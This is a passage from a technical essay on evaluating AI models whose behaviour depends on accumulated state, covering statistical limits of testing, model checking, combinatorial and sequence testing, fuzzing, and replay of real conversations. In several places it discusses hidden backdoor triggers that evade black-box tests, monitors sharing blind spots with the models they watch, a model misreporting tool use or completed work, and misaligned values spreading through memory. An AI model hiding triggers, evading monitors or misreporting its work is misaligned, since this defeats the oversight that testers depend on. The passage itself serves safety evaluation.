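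Asking each model more questions doesn't lower the limit much further. Suppose a tester runs twenty histories, asks each resulting model 1,000 questions, and gets only safe answers. Treating the 20,000 answers as independent would give a limit of 0.015%, which is far too low because answers from one model share a state. If 10% of histories produced a model that always answered harmfully, the tester's twenty histories would include none of them with probability $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. The extra questions help the tester judge whether each of the twenty states is harmful, but they give no information about states the tester hasn't reached. A later section covers the statistics of samples with many questions per history.

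The limit also applies only to the kind of use the tester sampled. A series of 50-turn histories with no failures gives no limit for 500-turn histories, and a limit for ordinary use doesn't apply to an attacker who chooses messages deliberately.

### Demonstrating very low failure rates

A limit of 0.1% may still be too high. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had one history, 0.1% of them would be 1.2 million people. To lower the limit to one in a million, a tester would need about three million clean histories. At fifty turns each, that is 150 million answers. A large developer could probably afford to generate that many, but it would also need a way to check them.

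Stricter reliability requirements soon become impossible to verify by testing. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission may have to be at most one in a billion. At that limit, a system would fail on average about once every $10^{10}$ hours. A tester would expect to wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

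These figures assume that the probability of failure stays constant. Butler and Finelli note that if it changes over time, a tester has to estimate it separately for each point in the mission, by putting the system into a random state typical of that point and then giving it random inputs. The same applies to a model that accumulates state, so a tester needs separate samples to estimate its probability of failure after a day of use and after a month.

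Some of Butler and Finelli's arithmetic is more encouraging for AI models. They assumed that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies of an expensive fault-tolerant system, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a language model. Testing can also run faster than real use. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Chatbot testing can save time in the same way, because a real user may send only a few messages a day and a simulated user can send the next one immediately. But Butler and Finelli warn that systems with few inputs usually take longer over each one, and that checking an answer can take longer than producing it. Both are probably true of a language model that writes long answers.

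Adding a monitor doesn't remove the need for testing. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 times and a monitor misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the monitor's misses are unrelated to what made the model fail, only one answer in a million is harmful and gets past the monitor, but that assumption has to be tested too. Butler and Finelli discuss the same assumption for safety systems in which separately written programs vote on each output. Knight and Leveson ran 27 such programs on a million inputs, and the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A monitor built from a similar language model might well share some of the blind spots of the model it watches.

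Engineers disagree about how far testing can go in less extreme cases. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest reliability can be claimed on scientific grounds. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though doing so is probably not practical in every case. Both positions are compatible with estimating that fewer than one history in 1,000 goes wrong.

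### When the test conditions miss the trigger

The 3/N limit depends on test histories resembling real ones. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) calculated how wrong an estimate can be when they don't. The analysis assumes a model that behaves unsafely only when a hidden trigger is present. The trigger occurs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ in testing and at least $\delta$ in use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that its developer tests mostly in dry weather and sells to someone in a snowy region.

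A safe model and an unsafe one give identical results until a test happens to include the trigger. After $m$ independent tests, the probability that none has done so is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If $L$ is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary inputs, the expected error of any estimate of the risk in use is, in the worst case, at least

$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^m$$

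Suppose the trigger appears in one test in 1,000 but in half of all real use, and $L$ is 1. After 100 tests, the expected error is at least 11 percentage points. After 3,000 tests, this minimum falls to 0.6 points, because the tester will probably have seen the trigger by then. Srivastava also shows that seeing it with 95% probability takes about $3/\varepsilon$ tests, which rearranges the rule for clean runs. Srivastava's trigger depends on a single input, but the calculation also holds for long-term use if a whole history counts as one input.

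The result is much weaker for testers who choose each question based on earlier answers. The minimum error is $(\varepsilon L/4)(1-m\varepsilon)$, which is tiny if the trigger is rare in testing. In the construction behind this result, the trigger is on average no more common in use than in testing. To make it common in use but practically impossible for these testers to find, Srivastava has to assume that somebody has hidden it with a cryptographic secret. That assumption is more realistic if an attacker has planted a backdoor than if behaviour has drifted.

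In Srivastava's last case, the tester can look inside the model with a probe that detects the trigger imperfectly. With enough samples, the tester can then make an estimate of any desired accuracy. But the tester may also use data from real deployment, so some of the advantage could come from better data rather than from looking inside the model.

### What the impossibility argument rules out

The general argument against complete coverage has three premises and a conclusion:

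1. The tester sees only inputs and outputs, from a finite number of histories.
2. The tester knows nothing about the update rule that limits what an untested history can do.
3. For any set of clean results, there is then a model with a harmful state that would have produced the same results.
4. So clean results can't prove that no history leads to a harmful state.

The third premise follows from the first two by Moore's method of building a machine that waits before it misbehaves. The conclusion doesn't imply that a harmful state exists or is likely. A model that waits exactly fifty turns before misbehaving is possible, but a tester may have good reason to think ordinary training wouldn't produce one.

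Developers can do most about the second premise. Suppose they can prove that each update halves the difference between any two states that receive the same message, as in the halfway memory. After seven shared messages, less than 1% of the original difference remains. If such small differences change behaviour only slightly, testing all $10^7$ combinations of seven messages from any one starting state would cover all $10^{50}$ histories. That test is large but possible. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend update rules with this property, called contractive rules. They also suggest limiting how much experience a system can accumulate, which would shorten the histories that testers need to cover.

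The first premise fails if the tester can inspect the state. For example, when an assistant's only lasting state is a page of notes in plain language, the tester can read it and look for dangerous instructions, but still has to find out how the model responds to the notes.

Recent theorems about AI systems have similar limits. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that behavioural tests can identify a class of models that comply under the tested conditions, but can't verify that a model is aligned in every context. It also states that such tests remain informative. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a theorem about gatekeeping AI agents, rules out certifying every safe program but leaves open certifying many of them.

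## What the testing of stateful software offers

Software engineers have long tested programs whose behaviour depends on their history, such as databases and operating systems. They can't try every history either, so they test a selection of histories or cover all of them by assuming something about the program. Many of their methods are useful for AI models that accumulate state, but the assumptions often don't hold for these models.

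### How the number of states multiplies

Suppose an assistant's memory holds ten yes/no facts about its user, which gives $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible memory states. The assistant also has a calendar tool that is idle, waiting or broken, and a permission setting with four levels. Any state of one part can occur with any state of the others, so the assistant has $1{,}024 \times 3 \times 4 = 12{,}288$ joint states. Two such assistants working together have about 151 million joint states, and three have about 1.9 trillion. A computer checking a million states a second would need about two and a half minutes for two assistants, three weeks for three and 720 years for four.

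In model checking, a tool explores every state a system can reach and checks whether a stated property always holds. If the property fails, the tool returns the steps that led to the failure. A central problem for this method is state-space explosion. Clarke, Klieber and colleagues (2012), in *Model Checking and the State Explosion Problem*, explain that the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables that make up the state. *Model checking* (2019) describes the same growth for programs that run in parallel, where the joint state space is the product of the separate ones. The method also needs a system with finitely many states, or a finite simplification of one. It has worked well on computer hardware, and the 2012 paper describes its use on software as just beginning.

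### Skipping orders that make no difference

Partial-order reduction lets a model checker explore fewer orderings of the steps in parallel programs. Five programs that each perform three steps and never touch each other's data can interleave in about 168 million ways, and the joint system has 1,024 states. Every order ends in the same state, so a model checker can follow one order and visit only 16 states. The model checker SPIN uses this method, which assumes that the steps commute, that no step makes another possible or impossible, and that the property being checked doesn't depend on the skipped intermediate states.

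Two messages to the same adaptive model usually fail the first condition, because its updates don't commute. Messages from different users meet the condition if the users' states are separate. For example, the tester doesn't need to try different ways of interleaving Anna's and Ben's conversations if they write to different memory stores, but does if both conversations change the same weights.

Agents that edit the same files in parallel are a harder case. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that nobody can tell in advance what an agent will read, so a tester can't easily establish that two agents are independent. Its protocol fixes an order when the agents start and notifies an agent when another's change may affect its plan. The agent then decides whether the plan still works and repairs it if not. If this succeeds, the result matches the order fixed at the start, which leaves far fewer outcomes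 to test. But success depends on the language model judging correctly whether a change matters.

### Treating many states as one

Abstraction groups states into classes and tests the classes. A tester might sort an assistant's pages of notes by whether they describe the reader as a child, as an adult or not at all. This reduces a huge number of possible pages to three classes. For the test to be exact, two conditions must hold:

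1. All the states in a class behave the same way with respect to the property under test.
2. The same message moves all the states in a class to the same next class.

The second condition is easy to overlook. Two pages may both describe the reader as a child, but one is almost empty and the other is full. A long message about a school trip could push the reader's age off the full page but not the other. The two copies, which were in the same class before the message, would then be in different classes. The tester could add a class for full pages, but every such distinction multiplies the number of classes.

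Engineers can sometimes prove both conditions from a program's code. No comparable proof exists for a large language model reading a page of notes, but a tester can try to refute the grouping. They might load 50 different pages from the "child" class, one at a time, and ask the same question about medicines each time. A single unsafe answer would show that the class is too broad. If all 50 answers are safe and the pages are a random sample, then by the rule for clean runs in the previous section, up to about 6% of pages could still produce unsafe answers.

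### Covering small combinations

Combinatorial testing gives up on covering every joint state and covers every small combination instead. The guide NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, from the US standards institute, uses the example of a word processor with ten formatting options, such as bold and italic, each either on or off. There are 1,024 possible settings. If a bug needs only two particular options to cause it, it is enough for every pair of options to occur in all four on/off combinations somewhere in the tests. Six tests can do this:

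| Test | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The table follows a construction in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011). Each option is on in three of tests 2 to 6, and no two options are on in the same three. So for any two options, one test has only the first on and another has only the second. Any two groups of three tests out of five must overlap, so some test has both on, and test 1 has both off. Ten options need at least six tests, and an eleventh option would require a seventh test. To cover every combination of settings for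 any three options, NIST uses 13 tests, and Lawrence and colleagues give 12 as the minimum.

The reduction in tests is greater for larger systems. NIST counts 172,800 configurations of an Android phone, but 29 of them are enough to cover every pair of settings and 137 are enough to cover every combination of three.

These small numbers are useful only if bugs depend on few factors. NIST studied failures in several kinds of software and found that combinations of at most four to six factors could trigger all of them. In a NASA database, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, and combinations of up to three values triggered 98%. But NIST warns that testing only pairs can miss 10% to 40% of bugs, or more.

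For an adaptive model, A to J could be ten events that might occur in a month of use, such as the user correcting the model, the model refusing a request, or the assistant rewriting its notes. Each row of the table then describes one history to generate. Generating twenty of each, to allow for chance, would make 120 long histories, which is a manageable number.

NIST's rule about small combinations comes from conventional programs, and there is some reason to doubt that it holds for a learned state. In the worked example for the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, a model reached a 50% chance of answering in character only after 36 examples. If each message is a factor, this change depends on dozens of factors together, and tests that cover pairs of messages would miss it. If the tester instead uses a single factor for whether the context contains many such examples, one test could reveal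 the change.

*M$^3$-Test* (2026), which tests models that answer questions about images, makes the same point about how testers divide up their inputs. Suppose there are five ways of altering an image, each at four strengths, and the same for the text of the question. If testers treat the image variant and the text variant as two factors, covering every pair of values takes all $20 \times 20 = 400$ combinations. If they treat the type and strength of each alteration as separate factors, there are four factors, and 25 tests can cover every pair. The smaller set could still miss a failure that occurs only when three factors take particular values.

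### Covering the order of events

The tests above record whether an event happened but not when. For programs that respond to events in sequence, engineers use sequence covering arrays, which are sets of tests that include every small group of events in every possible order. For pairs, two tests are enough however many events there are, because running all the events in any order and then in reverse puts every pair in both orders.

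Groups of three need more tests. Let W be the user correcting the model's tone, X the user uploading a document, Y the model refusing a request, and Z the assistant rewriting its notes. Four events have 24 possible orders, but these six contain every order of every three events, not necessarily next to each other:

WYXZ, XWZY, XYZW, YWZX, ZWXY, ZYXW

For instance, Z, W and X appear in that order in ZWXY and in the reverse order in XWZY. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012), in *Efficient Methods for Interoperability Testing Using Event Sequences*, developed the method for critical systems that receive signals from several sources, where there was too little time and money to test every order. Kuhn (2023) extended it from single events to combinations of input values in a particular order.

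*Generalized Coverage Criteria for Combinatorial Sequence Testing* (2022) sets out the assumption behind such tests. A tester who requires only that one event comes before another implicitly assumes that the order of the events before, between and after them doesn't affect whether the test finds the problem. This assumption may fail for a model with a learned state, because every earlier event can change how the model reacts to the next one. The basic method also uses each event only once, whereas the same event happens many times in conversations.

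In the driving experiments of Li and colleagues, most of the effect of order came from the first task, which makes these arrays look more promising. If order effects in deployed models are similarly simple, a few well-chosen sequences could reveal them.

### Random sequences that shrink

In property-based testing, the tester writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool generates random inputs to try to break it. Claessen and Hughes published QuickCheck, a well-known tool of this kind for the programming language Haskell, in 2000. For a program with state, the tool generates sequences of actions. For an assistant with a memory, the actions might be telling it a fact, correcting that fact, deleting that fact and asking a question. The tester also keeps a list of what the assistant should currently know. After every action, the tool checks the assistant against the list, for example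 by testing whether an answer reveals a deleted fact.

Such rules are called invariants when they should hold at every point in a history. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) proposes five for agents with lasting state. Roughly, stored permissions must not grow by themselves, information must not spread beyond the users or tasks it was meant for, and deletions must reach every copy. The system must also record where each item came from and be able to trace what it needs to undo. An agent that resets after each task satisfies all five trivially. The paper's pilot test sends an agent a stream of events and checks snapshots of its state, scoring how it changes and repairs its records, not only how well it answers. The pilot also showed that current memory software doesn't expose some of the information the checks need.

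A random sequence that breaks a rule may contain 200 actions, most of them irrelevant. Shrinking is an automatic search for a shorter sequence that still fails. The ddmin algorithm, which *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) credits to Zeller and Hildebrandt, works by removing pieces of different sizes. Suppose a model fails after eight messages, and the real cause is messages 3 and 6 together:

1. Try each half alone. Neither messages 1–4 nor 5–8 produce the failure.
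2. Split the history into four pairs. No pair fails alone, but the history still fails without messages 1 and 2, so drop them.
3. Try dropping the remaining pairs. Only 7 and 8 can go, which leaves messages 3 to 6.
4. Try single messages. Messages 4 and 5 can go, but the failure disappears without 3 or 6.

*SkillReducer* (2026) describes the algorithm for a monotone test, one where adding material to a failing case never makes it pass. An adaptive model can easily violate this. If an early message causes a problem and a later one corrects it, the history with both messages passes, but the history without the correction fails. The algorithm can still end with a failing history that would pass if any single message were removed, but it may never have tried a much shorter history that also fails.

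Random variation in the model's behaviour is a larger problem. Suppose a history and a shortened version of it each make the model fail 30% of the time. If the tester runs the shortened version five times, there is a 17% chance that the model never fails, which would lead the tester to conclude wrongly that the removed messages mattered. Ten runs reduce that chance to 3%. As in tests of order, the tester also has to choose between replaying the model's old answers and letting it write new ones.

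Researchers already use shrinking on the text that language models receive and produce. *SkillReducer* shortens the descriptions that tell an agent when to use a skill, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* removes examples from prompts. *TRIM* (2026) cuts unnecessary code from coding agents' changes, using the record of how the agent worked, and compares this with a version of ddmin that removes pieces of the finished code. *TRIM* can run the task's tests to check whether a shorter version still works. A tester who wants to shrink a 500-turn history usually has no such test, and must regenerate much of the conversation for every attempt.

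A failed property does not always indicate a bug. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an AI agent wrote properties for Python packages and reported failures. According to *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), the researchers reviewed 50 alarms from the 80% that a language model had ranked highest and judged 28 to be real bugs. Before reporting an alarm, the agent asked whether the failure could be reproduced, whether a caller could supply the input, and whether the code was claimed to have the property. When a model fails after a long history, a tester should likewise check that the failure recurs, that a real user could have produced the history, and that the developer intended the model to behave otherwise.

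### Fuzzing from a saved state

Fuzzing runs a program on large numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to find crashes. If the program has to reach a certain state first, repeating the set-up before every input takes most of the time. Snapshot fuzzing saves the program's memory after the set-up and reloads it for each new input. If an adaptive model needs 500 turns to reach a state of interest, trying 1,000 different next messages would take 501,000 answers starting from scratch each time, but 1,500 with a snapshot.

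This assumes that the snapshot contains everything that affects later behaviour. For a model running on the tester's own machines, the tester can usually copy all of its state, including any record of recent changes, such as the trace in Titans. An agent's surroundings are harder to copy. *CoAgent* notes that agents often work on live systems with no way to copy them or delay changes, so every action takes effect immediately. Reloading the agent doesn't undo the emails it has sent. Testers usually solve this by replacing the real tools with simulated ones whose state they can also save.

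*DoVer* (2025) describes several tools that return to an earlier point in an agent's run. AGDebugger lets a person rewind a run, edit it and continue, and the agent framework LangGraph can save checkpoints and branch from them. *DoVer* automates this for groups of agents by choosing a small change, running the rest again and measuring whether the agents get further with the task. It is designed to find out why a known failure happened, but a fuzzer could use the same checkpoints to look for new failures.

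Many fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input runs, and build on inputs that reach new parts. This doesn't help much with a language model, because almost every input runs the same code. Researchers have instead tried measuring which artificial neurons an input activates, but *M$^3$-Test* cites an evaluation in which higher neuron coverage didn't reliably mean finding more defects. A fuzzer can also search for inputs with high scores for harm, as a later section discusses.

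### Failures that appear with running time

Some programs pass every short test but fail after days of continuous use. A common cause is a memory leak, in which a program keeps requesting memory and never releases all of it. Engineers call this gradual degradation software ageing. The usual remedy, called rejuvenation, is to restart the program before it fails.

The software that runs language models also ages. Cotroneo and Cukic (2026), in *Characterizing Software Aging in GPU-Based LLM Serving Systems*, ran six set-ups for 36 hours each under steady requests. Almost nothing changed for a user, but the memory used by the main server process grew steadily in every set-up, by between 1.8 and 157 kilobytes an hour in the three main ones. Even the fastest leak would add only about 110 megabytes in a month, which isn't a practical problem. But all the set-ups ran the same model with fixed weights,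 so the growth came from the software around it. A tester who finds that a used model has become slow or unreliable should therefore load its saved state on a freshly started server to check whether the model or the server has changed.

Their statistical method also applies to measurements of drift. Consecutive memory readings were strongly correlated ($\rho \approx 0.99$). To allow for this, they multiplied the variance by $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$, which is about 199. The roughly 26,000 readings from one run were therefore equivalent to about 130 independent ones. Scores from consecutive turns of a conversation also tend to be correlated, so a tester who treats them as independent will find trends that aren't there.

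*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (2026) studied programs written by language models and concluded that passing functional tests isn't enough to show that such a program can run for a long time.

### The Patriot clock error

In the best-known failure of this kind, a Patriot missile defence system at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile on 25 February 1991, and the Scud killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, found that the system failed because it had been running for more than 100 hours.

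After detecting a missile, the Patriot calculated a small region of sky, called the range gate, where the missile should appear next. The calculation needed the missile's speed and the time. The computer counted time in tenths of a second as a whole number and then converted this to a number with a fractional part. It could use only 24 bits, so the conversion was slightly wrong, by about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth that had passed. The error grew in proportion to the running time:

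| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours, the target would be outside the range gate. Restarting the system reset the clock and took 60 to 90 seconds.

The designers had expected the Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place. On 11 February, the Army received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The system couldn't track a Scud once the shift reached 50%, which meant a limit of about 20 hours, but Army officials didn't calculate this. They wrote a software correction and released it on 16 February. On 21 February, they warned users that very long run times could cause a problem, but didn't say how many hours that meant. The correction reached Dhahran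 on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The Army had enough information to prevent the failure, because the error grew linearly and one measurement at eight hours was enough to predict the limit. A learned state may not change linearly. In the example based on the formula of Bigelow and colleagues, a straight line through the probabilities at zero and nine examples would reach 50% only after about 94 examples, whereas the formula reaches it after 36. A tester who uses measurements to set a limit on use therefore needs them at several lengths, including some beyond the planned limit.

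US commanders had portable recorders that could have measured the Patriot's performance, but they didn't use them because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. The Israelis did use recorders, and their data revealed the shift.

A planned reset, like the nightly one described earlier, also works for an adaptive model. But restarting the Patriot took about a minute, while resetting a model also erases what it has usefully learned. The alternatives are to return to an earlier snapshot or to remove only the harmful part of the state. Ding and colleagues call rollback the rarest capability in the systems they surveyed. They also warn that deleting a record may not remove its influence, because summaries made from it can remain.

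### Finite states, specifications and verdicts

An adaptive model has too many states, and too incomplete a specification, for a proof like Chow's. A tester can still check individual requirements, but *Model checking* (2019) notes that model checking can verify only those stated formally. The requirement that deleted facts never appear in later answers can be stated almost formally, but the requirement to give good advice to someone in distress can't, and failures to meet requirements like the second may matter most after long use.

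A tester who has a requirement still needs a way to decide whether each output meets it. NIST calls this the oracle problem, and notes that 1,000 test inputs are of little use if nobody knows what the right outputs are. The simplest solution is to look only for crashes. Testers can also build checks into the program, or compare its behaviour with a mathematical model of what it should do. For an adaptive model, built-in checks can cover permissions, deletions and tool calls. Assessing the quality of open-ended answers requires human or AI judges, who make mistakes and disagree with each other.

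Some teams avoid the problem by testing only the parts of an agent that behave predictably. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026), a study by BMW and Amazon Web Services, describes a method that records an agent's steps, replaces the language model's replies with fixed ones, and automatically checks whether the rest of the system responds correctly. The fixed replies make the test repeatable, so engineers can run it after every change to the code. But without the model's own replies, the test can't show how the model's behaviour changes with use.

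*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) suggests using an agent's trajectory, the record of what it observed, reasoned and did, as engineers use the execution trace of an ordinary program. If the agent's weights are frozen and the record of its context is complete, the trajectory can be enough to reconstruct its state at any step. If the weights change, the tester also needs saved copies of them, or must rerun every update in the original order.

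*AgentAssay* (2026) tries to measure how thoroughly testers have covered an agent. It scores five kinds of coverage between 0 and 1 and combines them with a geometric mean, so a zero on any one makes the total zero. One of the five is the share of the intended language models that the agent has been tested on. An agent meant to work with four models but tested on only one scores 0.25 for this kind of coverage, and its total is about 0.76 if the other four scores are 1.

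A similar score for accumulated states would be the share of intended states that a tester has tried. The total number of intended states is hard to establish, because a developer can list four models but has no list of the states that users will create. An approximate list would have to come from evidence about how people use the model.

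## Sampling realistic accumulated states

Engineers who can't list a program's states can still describe how people use it. In *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering*, John Musa (1993) proposed writing an operational profile, a list of the ways people use a system and the probability of each, and testing in the same proportions. If 70% of the requests to a booking system are searches, 25% are purchases and 5% are refunds, 1,000 tests should include about 700 searches, 250 purchases and 50 refunds. The failure rate in the tests is then an estimate of the failure rate in use.

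For a program with state, the order of requests matters too. A Markov usage model gives the probability of each kind of user action given the previous one. Suppose that after asking a chatbot a question, a user asks another with probability 0.6, corrects the model with probability 0.2 and leaves with probability 0.2. After a correction, the user asks a question with probability 0.5, makes another correction with probability 0.3 and leaves with probability 0.2. If every conversation starts with a question, a tester can generate any number of sequences from these probabilities and calculate some results directly. The average conversation has five user messages, because the user leaves after each one with probability 0.2. The probability $q$ that a conversation contains a correction satisfies $q = 0.2 + 0.6q$, so $q = 0.5$.

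This kind of usage model assumes that a user's next action depends only on the last one. Real users probably give up more readily after a third correction than after a first, and their reactions depend on how good the answers were. The tester can distinguish more kinds of action, but then has to estimate more probabilities from real logs. The usage model also gives only the kind of each message, so the tester needs another source for the text.

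### Which use the sample should represent

For an adaptive model, the profile has to describe the states in which people will use it. Let $\pi(z)$ be the share of use that happens in state $z$, and $f(z)$ the probability that the model fails a probe (a test question that leaves the state unchanged) in that state. The tester wants to estimate

$$F = \sum_z \pi(z)\, f(z)$$

To do so, the tester draws a sample of states from something close to $\pi$ and averages the results.

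"Share of use" can mean a share of messages or a share of users, and the choice can greatly change the measured failure rate. Suppose 90 light users send 10 messages each in a month and 10 heavy users send 210 each. The heavy users are 10% of users but send 70% of the messages. If their copies fail 10% of the time and the light users' copies fail 1% of the time, the failure rate is 7.3% averaged over messages and 1.9% averaged over users. A developer estimating how many bad answers its model will give needs the first figure, while the second describes the average user's copy.

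The profile also changes over time. If a product keeps users' memories when it upgrades the model, the new model starts with notes that the previous model wrote and only later works mostly from its own. A sample that represents the first week after release may not represent the sixth month.

### Replaying past conversations

The most direct source of realistic states is a record of real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at OpenAI on GPT-5-series models. They drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, kept each conversation up to and including that message, and had a newer model write the next reply. AI graders then checked the reply for problems such as sexual content or lying about the use of tools. After release, the team ran the same graders on real conversations with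 the new model and compared how often the problems occurred. The study covered about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from four releases.

Across 60 comparisons, the correlation between predicted and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Some of this agreement arises because some kinds of failure are always much more common than others. A harder test is to compare replay with the assumption that the new model will fail as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer to the real rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average error was no lower on the measure the team had chosen in advance. Among the 11 categories where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer in 8.

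Replay also produced one large error, underestimating how often GPT-5.4 used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test set-up and the real product, which they think better engineering could remove. Even with a realistic conversation, a test can give wrong estimates if its tools behave differently from the product's.

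The sample also omits some of the most relevant states. It includes only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excludes business accounts, the coding product Codex and conversations with attached files. Removing personal details will probably cause more trouble when testers replay stored memories, because memory stores consist largely of personal details.

Testers outside the company can't normally see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the method on WildChat, a public set of a million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies in about 100,000 of these conversations. In a related comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, against 1.75 with recent private data. The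 WildChat result is good for conversations two to three years old, but individual errors could be much larger. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11.

For accumulated states, these conversations are too short, which is a bigger problem than their age. About 67% of conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the models were close to their fresh state. Errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of agent-related failure, such as misreporting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll call for public datasets with long contexts, tools and several sessions.

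### When the new model answers differently

Replaying the user messages from a recorded conversation to a new model is exact only until the new model gives a different answer, because the user was reacting to the old model's replies. For example, if the old model confused two flights, the user may have written, "No, I meant the other one." This correction makes no sense if the new model got the flight right.

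OpenAI's method avoids most of this problem by generating only one reply. The new model still continues a conversation that another model wrote, which is the situation Khraishi and colleagues studied with their switch matrix. Williams and colleagues measured the effect by having GPT-5.4 continue conversations from GPT-5.2 and from GPT-5.4 in the same test set-up. Failure rates differed by at most a factor of about 2.5. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their predictions. These results are reassuring about failure rates in ordinary replies, but they provide little evidence about changes that build up over hundreds of turns.

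In principle, a tester can correct for the difference by giving more weight to histories that the new model would have been more likely to produce. Let $h$ be a recorded history, $Y$ the old model and $X$ the new one. The probability of $h$ is a product of the user's choices and the model's choices, and the user's part is the same for both models as long as the user reacts to the same words in the same way. It cancels, leaving the weight

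$$w(h) = \prod_t \frac{p_X(y_t \mid h_{<t},\, x_t)}{p_Y(y_t \mid h_{<t},\, x_t)}$$

where $h_{<t}$ is everything before turn $t$.

These weights quickly become too uneven to use. Suppose each reply is either warm or brisk, independently of earlier replies, and that the old model's replies are warm 50% of the time and the new model's 80%. Each warm reply then multiplies a history's weight by 1.6 and each brisk one by 0.4. The average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.36 per turn, so the effective sample size of 1,000 recorded histories falls to about 46 after ten replies and about two after twenty. Real replies differ in far more ways, so the effective sample size would fall faster.

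### Simulating users and their surroundings

A user simulator avoids the problem by writing each message in response to what the new model has just said. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose test environments with emulated users for this reason, but don't test how closely such users resemble real ones. It is also unclear whether the simulated user described earlier, who revealed tasks in pieces, was harder or easier to work with than a real one.

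The evidence about fidelity is better for simulated tools. Williams and colleagues took records of OpenAI staff using Codex and had one language model imitate the results that another model's tool calls would have produced. A third model saw the real and simulated continuations in random order and judged which was real. At first, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost exactly the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator could also consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool results and read-only versions of online services.

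Testers could judge a simulated user in the same way, by mixing its messages with real ones. Passing the test for a single message wouldn't make a long history realistic, because a judge can combine small clues from many messages. If a judge can tell real from simulated 55% of the time on one message, and its mistakes are independent, a majority vote of its verdicts on 100 messages is right about 84% of the time. A tester should also compare whole real and simulated histories on features such as how often users make corrections, how long they stay, and how often they return to an old subject. Even if each simulated user were perfectly realistic, the average result would be misleading if the tester simulated, for example, too many programmers and too few pensioners.

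### Scripted histories and use by staff

Memory researchers have written long artificial histories that testers can load into an assistant. LoCoMo, which Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, contains conversations spread over as many as 35 sessions. Language models wrote them from invented personalities and timelines of events, and people checked and edited them. LongMemEval, from the same year, hides the evidence for 500 questions among many chat sessions. Both mainly measure how well an assistant uses what it has stored, but an assistant could answer every question about its memories correctly even if those memories had made it more willing to give dangerous advice. Human editing can make a history consistent, but it doesn't tell a tester how common such a history is in real life, so the tester can't give it the right weight in $\pi$.

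Staff can use a model before its release, which gives it real work, reactions and memories. Records of staff use can also be replayed quite faithfully. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue staff conversations from Codex with simulated tools, and found failure rates similar to the real ones. They used about 120,000 records, all from sessions where they had the full state of the code.

But staff aren't typical users, and few employees of an AI company will spend six months using an assistant the way a nurse or a primary school teacher would. Staged use is also slow, because a six-month history takes six months to produce, and by then the developer may be ready to replace the model.

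### The causal-chain objection

Alex Mallen's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* makes the main objection to artificial memories. It argues that a developer might be able to build a memory bank as large as a real one without reproducing the long chain of causes that would have led to it. A real memory store develops over many rounds in which the model reads old notes, writes new ones and discards others. Notes that lead later copies of the model to preserve or repeat them become more common, and an artificial store hasn't been through this selection.

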